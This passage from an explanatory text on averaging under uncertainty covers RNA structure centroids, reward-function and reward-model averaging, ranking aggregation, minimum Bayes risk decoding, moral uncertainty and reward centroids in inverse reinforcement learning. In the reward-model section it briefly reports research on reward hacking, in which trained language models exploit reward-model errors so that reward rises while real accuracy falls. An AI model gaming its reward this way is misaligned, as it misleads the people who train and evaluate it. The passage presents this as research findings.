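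In another molecule, two clusters had probabilities of 0.554 and 0.446. A base pair found in every structure of the larger cluster and nowhere else would pass the threshold of one half, but one found in 85 percent of them would have a marginal probability of 0.47 and be excluded. The overall centroid can therefore omit much of the larger cluster's fold and every pair unique to the smaller cluster. Ding and colleagues found that neither this centroid nor the minimum free energy structure represented the molecule well.

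Their remedy is to report one centroid for each cluster, along with the cluster's probability. On average, the sampled structures were 12 percent closer to the nearest cluster centroid than to the overall centroid, and about 17 percent closer in molecules without a dominant cluster. Some improvement was inevitable, since several points can cover a distribution better than one. But a few centroids were enough, and each represented a group of similar structures instead of a mixture of incompatible ones.

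Ding and colleagues argue that messenger RNAs probably exist as a population of different structures. If so, reporting several structures may also be more accurate than reporting one, because the clusters describe real variation as well as the biologist's uncertainty. When a biologist needs a single structure, the cluster centroids can serve as a shortlist. *SeqFold* chooses among them using experimental data on the RNA.

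## What to average: parameters, reward functions, rankings or actions

The centroid of a set of RNA structures depends on describing each structure as a list of base pairs and comparing structures by counting the pairs that differ. Preferences have no single natural description. A designer can describe them with a few parameters, the reward of every action, a ranking of the actions, or just the best action. Each description has its own average or centre, and these can lead to different actions from the same posterior.

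### Parameters and reward functions

Suppose an agent moves along a line and gets a reward of 1 anywhere within distance 1 of a target. The target is at −3 with probability 0.45 and at +3 with probability 0.55. The average target is 0.45 × (−3) + 0.55 × 3 = 0.3. An agent that goes there is 3.3 away from one possible target and 2.7 away from the other, so it gets no reward in either case.

Averaging the reward functions instead gives an expected reward of 0.45 between −4 and −2, 0.55 between 2 and 4, and zero elsewhere. The agent then goes to +3, where it has a 55 percent chance of the reward.

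Choosing the most probable target also sends the agent to +3, but this rule and maximizing the mean reward function can lead to different actions when candidates overlap. Suppose the target is at −3 with probability 0.40, at 3 with probability 0.35 and at 4 with probability 0.25. Going to −3, the most probable target, gives a 40 percent chance of the reward. The mean reward function is highest between 3 and 4, where the chance is 60 percent. The average target is 0.85, which again earns nothing.

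Averaging the parameters gives the same result as averaging the reward functions if the reward is linear in the parameters:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Here each φ is a known feature of the state, such as the number of changes on a journey, and each w is a weight the agent must infer. Taking the expected value replaces each weight with its mean and leaves the features unchanged. In the Atari experiments by Brown and colleagues, for example, the reward was a weighted sum of 64 fixed features, so averaging the weights was the same as averaging the reward functions.

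The designer still has to average the right parameter. In the earlier example, the logarithm of w, the commuter's dislike of changing trains, is normally distributed. Averaging the logarithm gives w = 1, but the mean of w is 1.65. If a change saves time worth 1.3, an assistant that averages the logarithm recommends the change, while one that averages w recommends the direct train. The direct train is the better choice because the reward is linear in w, not in its logarithm.

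Averaging a parameter that enters the reward nonlinearly can still produce the right action. Suppose the agent on the line loses the square of its distance from the target. With the original two targets, its expected reward at position x is −(x − 0.3)² − 8.91, so the best position is the average target, 0.3. But an agent that plans as if the target were at 0.3 expects to lose nothing there, while its expected loss over both targets is 8.91. If it could opt out and lose 5 instead, it would wrongly refuse.

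### Averaging the weights of reward models

A reward model's scores are far from linear in the weights of its neural network. Averaging the weights of two networks can produce a useless network, even if both compute the same function. For example, a network might have two internal units that each multiply the input x by an incoming weight, replace a negative result with zero, and multiply the result by an outgoing weight. If both weights are 1 in one unit and −1 in the other, the units' outputs always add up to x. Swapping the units doesn't change this sum, but averaging the original network with the swapped one sets every weight to zero, so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

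Developers can avoid this problem by running several reward models on each answer and averaging their scores. The memory and computation needed then grow in proportion to the number of models. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, found conditions under which averaging the weights works too. Their method has three steps:

1. Start from a single pretrained language model, train it to write summaries, and save several versions along the way.
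2. Turn these versions into separate reward models by training them on the same comparisons, in different orders and with slightly different settings.
3. Average the models' weights, number by number, to get one reward model that costs no more to run than any of the originals.

Shared pretraining keeps the networks close enough for averaging their weights to work. Averaging the weights of two such networks gives a model at least as accurate as the two are on average, a property called linear mode connectivity. Networks trained from scratch lack it, even when they start from the same random weights. When the weights differ only slightly, the scores are nearly linear in the differences, so averaging the weights gives nearly the same result as averaging the scores. In tests on 92,000 comparisons of summaries from unfamiliar sources, the two methods differed in accuracy by less than a percentage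 point.

The results of averaging weights and averaging scores differed more when the data contained errors. Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels on a quarter of the training comparisons. The model with averaged weights reproduced fewer of the false labels than the averaged scores did, and it was slightly more accurate on unfamiliar summaries. Analysis of a simplified two-layer network suggests why. If a fraction p of the training runs learn to use some feature, averaging the scores gives that feature a strength of p. Averaging the weights gives it p², because the feature passes through both layers and averaging scales it by p in each. For example, a feature that one run in five learns keeps 20 percent of its strength in the averaged scores but only 4 percent in the averaged weights.

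This helps if the rare features come from false labels, which each run memorises differently. It also means that averaging weights is not just a way to get the mean reward function with less computation. If a feature had a 20 percent chance of mattering to people, the mean reward function would give it 20 percent of its strength.

Ramé and colleagues then trained language models to write summaries that score well. A model trained using a reward model with averaged weights beat one trained using a single reward model in 79.4 percent of comparisons, as judged by a larger language model that had also labelled the training data. Averaging the weights of two reward models also worked better than averaging their scores, but the researchers didn't test averaged scores with larger groups because running several models took too much computation.

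The gains came partly from less reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a rate at which averaging the scores of more reward models reduces reward hacking. However, averaging removes only the errors that differ between models. If each model's error has a variance of 1 and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four models reduces the variance to 0.625, and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5.

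*Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that groups of reward models are still open to reward hacking when all their members make similar errors. Using models from different developers does not necessarily prevent this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the average judgement of four models from different families. The trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell, while the average reward kept rising. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also notes that averaging either scores or weights leaves blind spots that a language model can exploit.

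### Rankings and pairwise majorities

Each candidate in the four-action example also ranks the actions: A, B, C, D under R1; D, B, C, A under R2; and D, C, B, A under R3. The Kendall tau distance, a common measure of how far apart two rankings are, counts the pairs of items that they put in opposite orders. The ranking with the smallest expected distance is called the Kemeny median, which *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) compares to the median of a set of numbers. The Kemeny median is the centroid of the rankings, with pairs of actions in place of base pairs.

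| Pair | Probability that the action named first is better | Its expected lead |
|---|---|---|
| D and A | 0.60 | 2.30 |
| D and B | 0.60 | −4.85 |
| D and C | 0.60 | −3.70 |
| B and C | 0.75 | 1.15 |
| B and A | 0.60 | 7.15 |
| C and A | 0.60 | 6.00 |

Taking the more probable order for each pair gives D, B, C, A. This is a valid ranking, so no other ranking has a smaller expected distance. On average it gets 2.25 of the six pairs wrong, compared with 2.65 for the ranking by expected reward, which is B, C, D, A. But D, the top choice in the pairwise ranking, has an expected reward of only 0.3.

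The distance counts each pair as right or wrong, however large the difference in reward. D is better than B by 2 under R2 and by 5 under R3, which adds 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 1.95 to D's expected lead. B is better than D by 17 under R1, which subtracts 0.40 × 17 = 6.8. If the reward for D under R1 were −1,000 instead of −10, the ranking would still put D first, although its expected reward would be −395.7. Ignoring the size of rewards can help only when the designer cannot compare them across candidates.

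Pairwise majorities can also fail to form a ranking. Suppose three equally probable candidates rank actions A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two thirds, so the majorities form a cycle, much as a consensus structure can fall outside the allowed set. The three original rankings are all Kemeny medians, and each gets 4/3 pairs wrong on average.

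Finding a Kemeny median is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast on every large problem. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* notes that the problem is easy when the pairwise probabilities are consistent enough to rule out such circles, because the median then orders the items by how many others they beat. For harder cases, *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) describes a faster method that uses differences in position between rankings. The total distance of its answer is at most twice the minimum.

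The usual way of fitting a reward model to comparisons follows a different rule. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the fitted scores depend on each option's average win rate against the others. Suppose the three candidates described the preferences of groups making up 40, 35 and 25 percent of people, and everyone always chose the action they preferred. If developers collected the same number of comparisons for each pair, D would win 60 percent of its comparisons, B 58 percent, C 42 percent and A 40 percent. The fitted reward model would therefore rank D first, as the Kemeny median does.

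Average win rates also depend on which other options are available. Because B usually beats C, adding a near-copy of C would raise B's win rate to 62.5 percent and leave D's at 60 percent. B would then come first, even though nobody's opinion of B or D had changed. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* weights options differently in the fit so that near-copies don't distort it.

### The action most likely to be best

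D is also the action most likely to be optimal, with a probability of 0.60. An assistant that applies all-or-nothing loss to actions therefore chooses D, because this minimises its chance of picking a suboptimal action. If it applies the same loss to reward functions, it selects R1 and therefore A. The result depends on whether the designer adds up the probabilities of candidate reward functions that recommend the same action before choosing the most probable option. Both versions treat all mistakes as equally bad.

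Choosing the action most likely to be optimal causes a further problem when there are several steps. Suppose the commuter can take the southern line or go north to an interchange and change there to either an express or a local train. Three candidate reward functions give these rewards for the whole journey:

| Probability | North, then express | North, then local | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
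| 0.10 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

At the first station, going north is optimal with probability 0.55. At the interchange, the local train is the better choice with probability 0.55, because it has a higher reward than the express under the third candidate. An assistant that follows the majority at each station therefore goes north and takes the local train. This combination is optimal under only one candidate, which has a probability of 0.10. Its expected reward is 1.45, compared with 4.5 for the express and 7.8 for the southern line.

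With more decisions, the result can break a rule that every candidate plan obeys. Suppose the commuter's travel budget covers two of three extras, and a different pair is best under each of three equally probable candidates. Each extra is in two of the three pairs, so an assistant that decides on each extra separately by majority buys all three and exceeds the budget.

If actions are continuous, a designer might average them directly. This can fail, just as averaging the targets can. If one plan steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, the average plan hits it. *Rewarded soups* (2023) instead averages the weights of policies trained from the same pretrained model for different rewards. It assumes that, on each reward, the averaged policy scores at least as high as the average of the original policies' scores. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference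 Alignment* (2025), which applies the idea to simulated traffic, argues that the averaged policy can exceed that average, and that mixing weights therefore works better than mixing trajectories.

But matching the average of the policies is a weak guarantee. In the four-action example, the best policy is A for R1 and D for both R2 and R3. Sampling one of these policies from the posterior gives an expected reward of 0.40 × (−2) + 0.60 × 0.3 = −0.62. The averaged policy could meet the guarantee and still do far worse than B, which earns 5.15.

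### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

A language model's output can also stand in for the whole distribution of outputs it might have produced. For a given prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible text. Decoding is the step of choosing one of these texts. Greedy decoding takes the most probable next word, or piece of a word, at every step. Beam search keeps several promising beginnings to find a more probable text overall.

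The most probable text can be a poor answer. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, note that wider beam searches can produce empty outputs, repeated phrases or copies of the prompt. One reason is that a good answer usually has many possible wordings. If 1,000 good wordings have a probability of 0.0009 each and an empty answer has 0.001, the empty answer is the most probable text, even though the good wordings together have 90 percent of the probability.

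Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding selects a typical text instead. It draws several samples from the model, measures how similar each is to the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between texts 1 and 2, 0.2 between 1 and 3, and 0.1 between 2 and 3. The averages for the three texts are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.15, so MBR returns text 1. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this text the medoid, the most central member of the sample.

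Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can use any measure of similarity between texts. If the measure is 1 for texts with the same final answer and 0 otherwise, MBR decoding becomes a majority vote, a method called self-consistency that is common for mathematics problems. Other measures count shared words or use a second language model to score how well one text answers the prompt, with another text as the reference answer.

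The main alternative to MBR decoding is best-of-n selection, in which a judge or reward model scores each sample separately and the program returns the highest-scoring one. This relies on the judge scoring good answers highly, whereas MBR decoding relies on the samples clustering around a good answer.

### Tests against the most probable text and best-of-n

In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) compared these methods on five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, drawing 30 samples for each prompt. Prometheus, a small judge model, scored each sample on its own for best-of-n and against the other samples for MBR. A stronger model then compared the chosen answers with GPT-4's answers to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval.

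| Method | Average change in win rate from greedy decoding, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| MBR with the Prometheus judge | +3.6 |
| Best-of-n with the Prometheus judge | +1.7 |
| MBR with BERTScore, a neural measure of similarity | +1.5 |
| MBR with ROUGE, which counts shared words | +1.3 |
| Beam search | −0.5 |
| MBR with text embeddings | −1.4 |

Searching harder for a probable text made the answers slightly worse. The measure of similarity mattered at least as much as the choice between MBR and best-of-n, since MBR with text embeddings did worse than greedy decoding. On another test, MT-Bench, MBR beat best-of-n with all six judges. Wu and colleagues suggest that judges are more reliable when they have a reference answer, and that averaging over many references reduces the effect of their mistakes.

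MBR decoding takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples. With 30 samples, best-of-n needs 30 scores and MBR needs 870. To avoid this computation, Wu and colleagues trained models to prefer the texts that MBR ranked highest over those it ranked lowest. After three rounds of training, the win rate of a 13-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding rose from 8.2 to 15.3 percent, above the 13.6 percent it had reached with MBR before training.

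MBR doesn't always beat best-of-n. In *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025), Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues tested both on 500 competition mathematics problems. The best standard method was sometimes best-of-n and sometimes a vote in which each sample counted in proportion to its reward. Best-of-n did much better when a small language model had a much stronger reward model. It was also the best standard method on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where MBR compared programs by their shared text. That is a poor measure for code because programs that look different can do the same thing.

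Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues combined the two approaches by weighting each sample by exp(R/β) before the vote, where R is its reward. Suppose six samples give one answer with a reward of 0.5 each, and four give another with a reward of 0.7 each. With β = 1 the first answer wins, by 9.9 to 8.1, and with β = 0.1 the second wins, by about 4,390 to 890. The method therefore approaches a plain vote as β grows and best-of-n as β shrinks. In their tests, it mostly matched or beat the best standard method, but they had to adjust β to the pair of models. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) instead picks the highest-scoring sample from each of many random subsets and then takes a vote among these.

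Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, a single sample is right 30 percent of the time, but a vote over many samples is almost never right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, studied this problem in two language models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. They calculated how well a program could do if it knew in advance which problems would benefit from a vote of five samples. In all 12 cases, this program was 9 to 74 percent more accurate than one that always voted, and it used at most 30 percent as much computation. These figures are upper limits because no real program has such foresight, but they show that voting often replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

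*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) likewise finds that models often produce a correct answer that isn't the most common one, and trains a small ranking model to pick it out. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (2026) represents the sampled answers as points in a space of meanings and picks one near the centre. This lets it use agreement between differently worded answers, which a plain vote treats as unrelated. Its average accuracy was never below that of self-consistency.

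All these methods return one of the samples. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) instead build a new answer, as the centroid estimator does. For questions with several correct answers, they convert each of 20 samples into a set of items and keep every item that appears in at least half of the sets. The table shows the average number of wrong or missing items.

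| Model | Beam search | Most frequent set | Best sample by MBR | New set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.674 | 0.692 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.953 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.858 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.581 | 0.563 | 0.551 | 0.525 |

The new set had the fewest errors in every case, and the gains were largest when the samples disagreed most. For questions with a single answer, where the best choice is the most frequent one, this method and beam search performed almost the same.

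The new set can also be empty. If a model is asked which oceans border the United States and its three samples are "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian", no ocean appears in half of them. Tomov and colleagues regard the empty set as a useful way to abstain. It minimises the expected number of errors, but a person who needs at least one suggestion would be better off with any of the three samples.

### Matching the loss to the use

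Tomov and colleagues' results for summaries illustrate the risk of minimising the wrong loss. They converted each summary into a set of relations between people, places and things, and again kept the relations that appeared in at least half of the samples. The resulting set had the fewest errors for all four models. But on the F-score, which gives no credit for correctly leaving relations out, at least one ordinary decoding method did better for every model. With Qwen 3 4B, for example, greedy decoding scored 0.239 and the combined set scored 0.222.

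Sakai and colleagues found a similar dependence in translation. They adjusted four components of the MBR calculation across 12 tests with three language pairs. The best settings depended mainly on the similarity measure and changed little between tests.

The biologists' rule of choosing a loss to fit the use carries over to assistants, but Hamming distance does not, because a user cares about what happens after the assistant acts. Hamada and colleagues state the rule in a form that lets the truth and the answer be different kinds of object, so the truth can be a reward function, the answer an action, and the gain the reward of that action. In the four-action example, maximising the expected gain selects B, while minimising the expected number of pairs in the wrong order selects D.

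## How the scale and the prior decide the average

In the four-action example, the assistant picks B when it uses the mean only because the three candidate reward functions share a scale. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant leaves its best policy unchanged, but it changes how much the function influences the mean. Suppose the designer multiplies R3 by ten. D is still the best action under R3 and A the worst, but the expected values become −24.5 for A, 7.4 for B, 13 for C and 13.8 for D, so the assistant picks D. With a factor between about 2.5 and 8.4, it would pick C.

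Adding a constant to all four of a candidate's rewards has no such effect, because it raises every action's mean by the same amount. The designer only has to decide how a gain under one candidate compares with a loss under another.

### Ways to fix the scale

In the Boltzmann model, mistakes reveal the scale. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference in value between the options:

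Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, a′) = (1/β) log [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)]

A commuter who takes the direct train 73 percent of the time therefore values it 1 unit more than the alternative if β is 1, and 10 units more if β is 0.1. For a fixed β, R3 and ten times R3 predict different error rates, so enough data will separate them. But this assumes β is the same under every candidate. If β were one tenth as large under R3, the same choices would fit rewards ten times as large. If the expert never errs, the choices give no information about the scale.

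The designer can instead rescale every candidate to run from 0 to 1. The means are then 0.40 for A, 0.82 for B, 0.77 for C and 0.60 for D, so B wins again, whether or not someone has multiplied R3 by ten. But the designer is now assuming that the gap between the best and worst action matters equally whichever candidate is true, which rules out the possibility that the person would hardly care under R3 and would care a great deal under R1.

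The designer can also give the candidates equal variance by subtracting each candidate's average reward over the four actions and dividing by the standard deviation. A candidate's influence then depends on the spread of all its rewards, not only on the two extremes. B wins here too, with 0.45 against 0.32 for C.

Both kinds of rescaling depend on which actions are on the list. Suppose there is a fifth action, E, worth −10 under R1 and −200 under R2 and R3. Nobody would choose it, but it widens the range of R2 and R3, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the other actions under those candidates. R1 then has the most influence on the average, and the assistant picks A with either kind of rescaling, while the plain mean still selects B.

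The designer can avoid this problem by picking a reference outcome that is assumed to matter equally under every candidate and measuring everything else against it, but choosing that outcome is difficult. Suppose the commuter finds a change of trains as bad as either 5 or 30 extra minutes of travel, with equal probability, and changing would save 10 minutes. If a minute counts as 1 under both candidates, the change is as bad as 17.5 minutes on average, and the assistant recommends the direct train. If a change counts as 1 under both, ten extra minutes count as either 2 or 0.33, an average of 1.17, and the assistant recommends changing, even though the evidence and the probabilities are the same. Using minutes is right if the candidates differ in how much the commuter dislikes changing, and using the change is right if they differ in how much the commuter values time.

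### The same problem in moral philosophy

Someone unsure which moral theory is correct also has to act on several candidates at once. They might give some credence to utilitarianism, which could require them to lie to save a life, and some to a theory that forbids lying. Philosophers call the value a theory assigns to an option the option's choiceworthiness.

One proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. If R1, R2 and R3 were moral theories, this rule would select A. It requires no comparison between theories, but splitting R1 into near-copies would change the choice, as it does for the MAP estimate.

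The main rival is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means weighting each theory's score for an option by the credence in that theory, adding the results, and choosing the option with the highest total. This is equivalent to using the mean reward function, and Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, write it as a reward function that an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise. They point out that if one theory uses "utils" and another "micro-utils", the second gets undue weight. They also doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology, which judges actions by rules, share a common scale.

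Where theories share no common scale, Ecoffet and Lehman propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its numbers. Variance normalisation is one way to achieve this, and earlier philosophical work had argued for it in single decisions. Using it for an agent that makes many decisions also requires choosing which variance to equalise. They take the variance of a theory's Q-values across the actions in each state, then average it over the states the agent encounters. The scale and the policy therefore depend on each other, although both stabilised in their experiments.

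They also tested Nash voting, which treats each theory as a voter with a budget of votes to spend over time, trying to get the best outcome by its own standards. Its two flaws are that a theory spends its votes just as freely when little is at stake for it, and that an action no theory ranks first can never win, which would exclude B in the four-action example.

Borda voting uses only the order in which each theory ranks the options. Under each theory, an option gets one point for every option it beats, weighted by the credence in that theory. The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed it for theories that rank options without scoring them. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) describes a framework for three kinds of theory: those with comparable scores, those with scores on unrelated scales, and those with rankings alone. Ecoffet and Lehman follow MacAskill in suggesting that the comparable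 theories be averaged first and the result treated as a single theory alongside the rest.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory (R1's rewards) | 10 | 7 | 4 | −10 | A |
| Mean, as given | −2 | 5.15 | 4 | 0.3 | B |
| Mean, with R3 multiplied by ten | −24.5 | 7.4 | 13 | 13.8 | D |
| Mean, each candidate rescaled from 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.60 | B |
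| Mean, equal variance | −0.63 | 0.45 | 0.32 | −0.14 | B |
| Borda points | 1.20 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.80 | D |

By Arrow's theorem, which Ecoffet and Lehman discuss, a deterministic voting rule must let a single theory decide everything if it meets two conditions: an option never wins when every theory prefers the same other option, and adding an option never changes the choice between the existing ones. A deterministic rule that shares influence among theories must therefore violate at least one of these conditions. Both kinds of rescaling violate the second when E is added.

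For one person's preferences, the question of scale has an answer in principle, because there is a fact about how many minutes the commuter would give up to avoid a change. It is less clear what fact could settle how a broken promise under one moral theory compares with lost happiness under another.

### A uniform prior that favours some policies

The scale also affects the average through the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a uniform prior for a designer who knows nothing about the rewards. Such a prior needs limits, because a uniform distribution over all real numbers doesn't exist. A common choice is to let every reward range from −1 to 1, which makes the set of possible reward functions a cube with one dimension for each combination of state and action.

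Lazzati and Metelli (2026), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, show that this prior is less neutral than it looks. They consider an assistant that has watched an expert in one environment and must act in another, perhaps under a constraint such as a limit on cost. Every reward function in the feasible set explains the expert's behavior, but the best policy in the new environment depends on which one the assistant uses. The paper sorts existing methods into three groups.

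- Best-case methods pick some reward function from the feasible set and act on it, which works if the pick happens to be right. Choi and Kim's MAP method is in this group.
- Worst-case methods minimise the largest regret over the feasible set. They need a bound on the rewards, because the largest regret can otherwise be infinite for every policy.
- Average-case methods, including Ramachandran and Amir's, minimise the average regret, with a prior to weight the reward functions.

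Lazzati and Metelli prefer the average case as a compromise between optimism and excessive caution. But they want a prior under which the expert is equally likely to demonstrate any policy, and the cube does not provide one.

The counterexample has two states with two actions each. In state 1, the expert can stay or move to state 2. In state 2, both actions lead back to state 2. If the expert cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present, only three rewards matter: the reward for staying in state 1 and the rewards for the two actions in state 2. Under the cube prior, each of the three is equally likely to be the highest, so staying is optimal with probability one third and moving with probability two thirds. Two of the four deterministic policies stay in state 1 and two leave it, so each policy that stays is optimal with probability one sixth and each that leaves with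 probability one third. An even split would give each policy one quarter.

A similar thing happens with experts who make mistakes. In a single state with two actions and β = 1, the set of rewards in the cube that would lead an expert to choose each action half the time has size 2. For an expert who chooses one action a third of the time, the set has size 1.31. Large differences between two bounded rewards are rarer than small ones, so the prior gives more weight to people who are nearly indifferent.

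This may not be a defect. If state 2 offers two activities and state 1 only one, a person with unknown tastes is probably more likely to prefer state 2. Lazzati and Metelli also prove that, for an expert who always acts optimally, the bias disappears on average across environments whose transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, though not in each one. In most environments, a prior that is uniform over rewards can't also be uniform over policies.

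### Correcting the prior

Lazzati and Metelli obtain a prior that is uniform over policies by changing what they bound. Any reward function can be written as

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + Adv(s, a)

where V(s) is the best value achievable from state s. Adv(s, a), the advantage, is zero for the best action and negative for the others, and measures how much worse they are. The terms in V have the form of potential shaping, so for an optimal expert they can take any values without changing the expert's behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli put bounds on V and Adv instead of on the rewards, and then treat all the resulting reward functions as equally probable.

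For an optimal expert, this needs one more correction, because converting a range of values and advantages into a set of reward functions changes its volume by an amount that depends on the policy. In the two-state example with γ = 0.9, the conversion multiplies the volume by 0.01 for the policies that stay in state 1 and by 0.1 for those that leave. Lazzati and Metelli compensate by allowing a wider range of values for the policies whose volume shrinks more, here from −10 to 10 for the first pair and from −3.16 to 3.16 for the second. With two states, these ranges cover areas of 400 and 40, which both become 4 after the conversion, so all four policies have the same probability.

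The resulting prior differs between environments and between models of the expert. This is odd if the prior describes beliefs about a person's tastes, which don't change when a new railway line opens. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge this but say they don't assume the expert's reward came from this distribution, and use it only to spread weight evenly over policies. The average regret they minimise therefore need not match the regret anyone expects.

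### Planning for the reward centroid

Once the designer has a prior, the assistant can again minimise average regret by planning for the mean reward function, which Lazzati and Metelli call the reward centroid. Biologists use "centroid" differently, for the allowed candidate nearest the mean. Lazzati and Metelli's proof follows Ramachandran and Amir's and adds that the result still holds when the choice of policy is constrained, because the best achievable value is still the same whichever policy the assistant picks. If a constraint rules out B in the four-action example, the assistant takes C, which has the next highest mean.

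With the corrected priors, the centroid has a simple formula and needs no sampling. In this formula, π_E(a | s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and n is the number of actions.

| Model of the expert | Reward centroid, after rescaling |
|---|---|
| Always optimal | 1 for the expert's action in a visited state, 0 for the other actions there, 1/n for every action in an unvisited state |
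| Maximum causal entropy, which adds a bonus for unpredictable choices | log π_E(a \| s) |
| Boltzmann-rational | log [π_E(a \| s) / largest π_E in that state] |

The formulas are simple because positive and negative values of V are equally likely under the prior, so V averages to zero and only the advantages remain. For an optimal expert, the chosen action has an advantage of zero, and the other actions all have the same negative average advantage. Rescaling turns these two values into 1 and 0. In an unvisited state, each of the n actions is best in an equal share of the possible policies, so each gets 1/n. For the other two models, the expert's choice probabilities determine the advantages exactly, and the formulas assume that the expert visits every state.

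The two logarithmic formulas rank the actions within a state the same way, but they can give different rewards across states. If an expert chooses evenly among five actions, each action gets a reward of −1.61 under the maximum entropy formula and 0 under the Boltzmann formula. An assistant that plans with the maximum entropy rewards therefore has a reason to avoid states where the expert's choices varied.

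An assistant can estimate the centroid from recorded demonstrations alone. If the expert is optimal, the assistant only has to record which actions the expert took in each state, and Lazzati and Metelli bound the number of demonstrations it needs to get the centroid exactly. For example, if the expert visits 100 states and the least visited appears in 5 percent of demonstrations, about 152 demonstrations suffice with 95 percent confidence. Each demonstration must have at least as many steps as there are states. Under the other models of the expert, the assistant needs more data because it has to estimate frequencies.

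If the assistant acts in the same environment as the expert and has the right model of the expert, planning for the centroid gives a policy that is optimal under the expert's true reward function. Lazzati and Metelli simulated the more interesting case, a changed environment, on a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The expert could move in four directions or stay put, and in the new grid each directional action moved the agent the opposite way. They also varied the starting square and the discount factor, and closed off certain squares in some runs.

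The centroid policy behaved much like an imitating policy, which was designed to visit states and take actions in the new grid about as often as the expert had in the old one. Both moved toward the squares the expert had visited and repeated what the expert did there. The main difference was that the imitating policy favoured squares where the expert had spent more time, while the centroid policy treated all visited squares equally. The results were similar for experts who sometimes acted randomly.

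So without other information, acting on the average mostly means repeating the expert's actions, even when they no longer have the same effect. Suppose the expert started in the left-hand corner, chose "right" twice and stayed in the third square. The centroid gives a reward of 1 for each of those choices. In the reversed grid, choosing "right" in the corner pushes the agent into the wall. If the agent stays in the corner when this happens, it can collect 1 at every step by choosing "right" forever. It would then never reach the third square, even if that was what the expert wanted. A designer who knew that rewards depend only on location could have ruled this out, but that knowledge would be extra information.

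The commuter's case is similar. When the direct line closes, the optimal-expert centroid doesn't help choose a substitute, because it gives a reward of 0 to every action at the station except boarding the direct train.

The corrected prior may also be biased in the new environment. Lazzati and Metelli give an example in which both actions in state 1 originally lead back to state 1, and the corrected prior treats them equally. In the new environment, the second action leads to state 2. With one choice of their bounds and a discount factor close to 1, the same prior makes leaving state 1 optimal with probability two thirds, the same imbalance as under the cube. Since the assistant has to act in the new environment, it isn't clear why the prior should be neutral in the old one.

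### When the candidates are different people

So far the posterior has described uncertainty about one person, but it may instead describe a population. If R1, R2 and R3 describe groups making up 40, 35 and 25 percent of an assistant's users, the average still favours B, although 60 percent of users would choose D. More evidence won't rule out any of these groups, so averaging now means judging how much one group should lose for another's benefit. The representative estimator for related RNAs makes the same trade-off between sequences, though less is at stake.

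Choosing the scale also becomes a moral question. Multiplying R3 by ten now makes outcomes for a quarter of the users count ten times as much. Rescaling each user's rewards to run from 0 to 1 gives everyone equal influence, including those who hardly care about the outcome.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) argues for averaging people's rewards because other ways of combining them are not well defined. Comparisons don't reveal the zero point of anyone's rewards. Adding 5 to all of one person's rewards leaves their choices unchanged, but it can change which option does best for the worst-off person, or which has the highest product of rewards. The paper proves that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. Equal weights are then the natural choice. The argument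 shows what comparisons can support, not what is fair, so someone who cares most about the worst off would conclude that designers need better data.

### Standard preference learning as a Borda count

Reward models trained in the usual way rank options by their average win rate instead of computing this average. This is why the fitted reward model put D first in the four-action example. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that training produces this ranking when comparisons depend on something missing from the data, such as who made them, and identify the rule as a Borda count.

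*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that an option with a higher observed average win rate must have a higher score. At the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, and raising an option's score always raises its predicted win rate.

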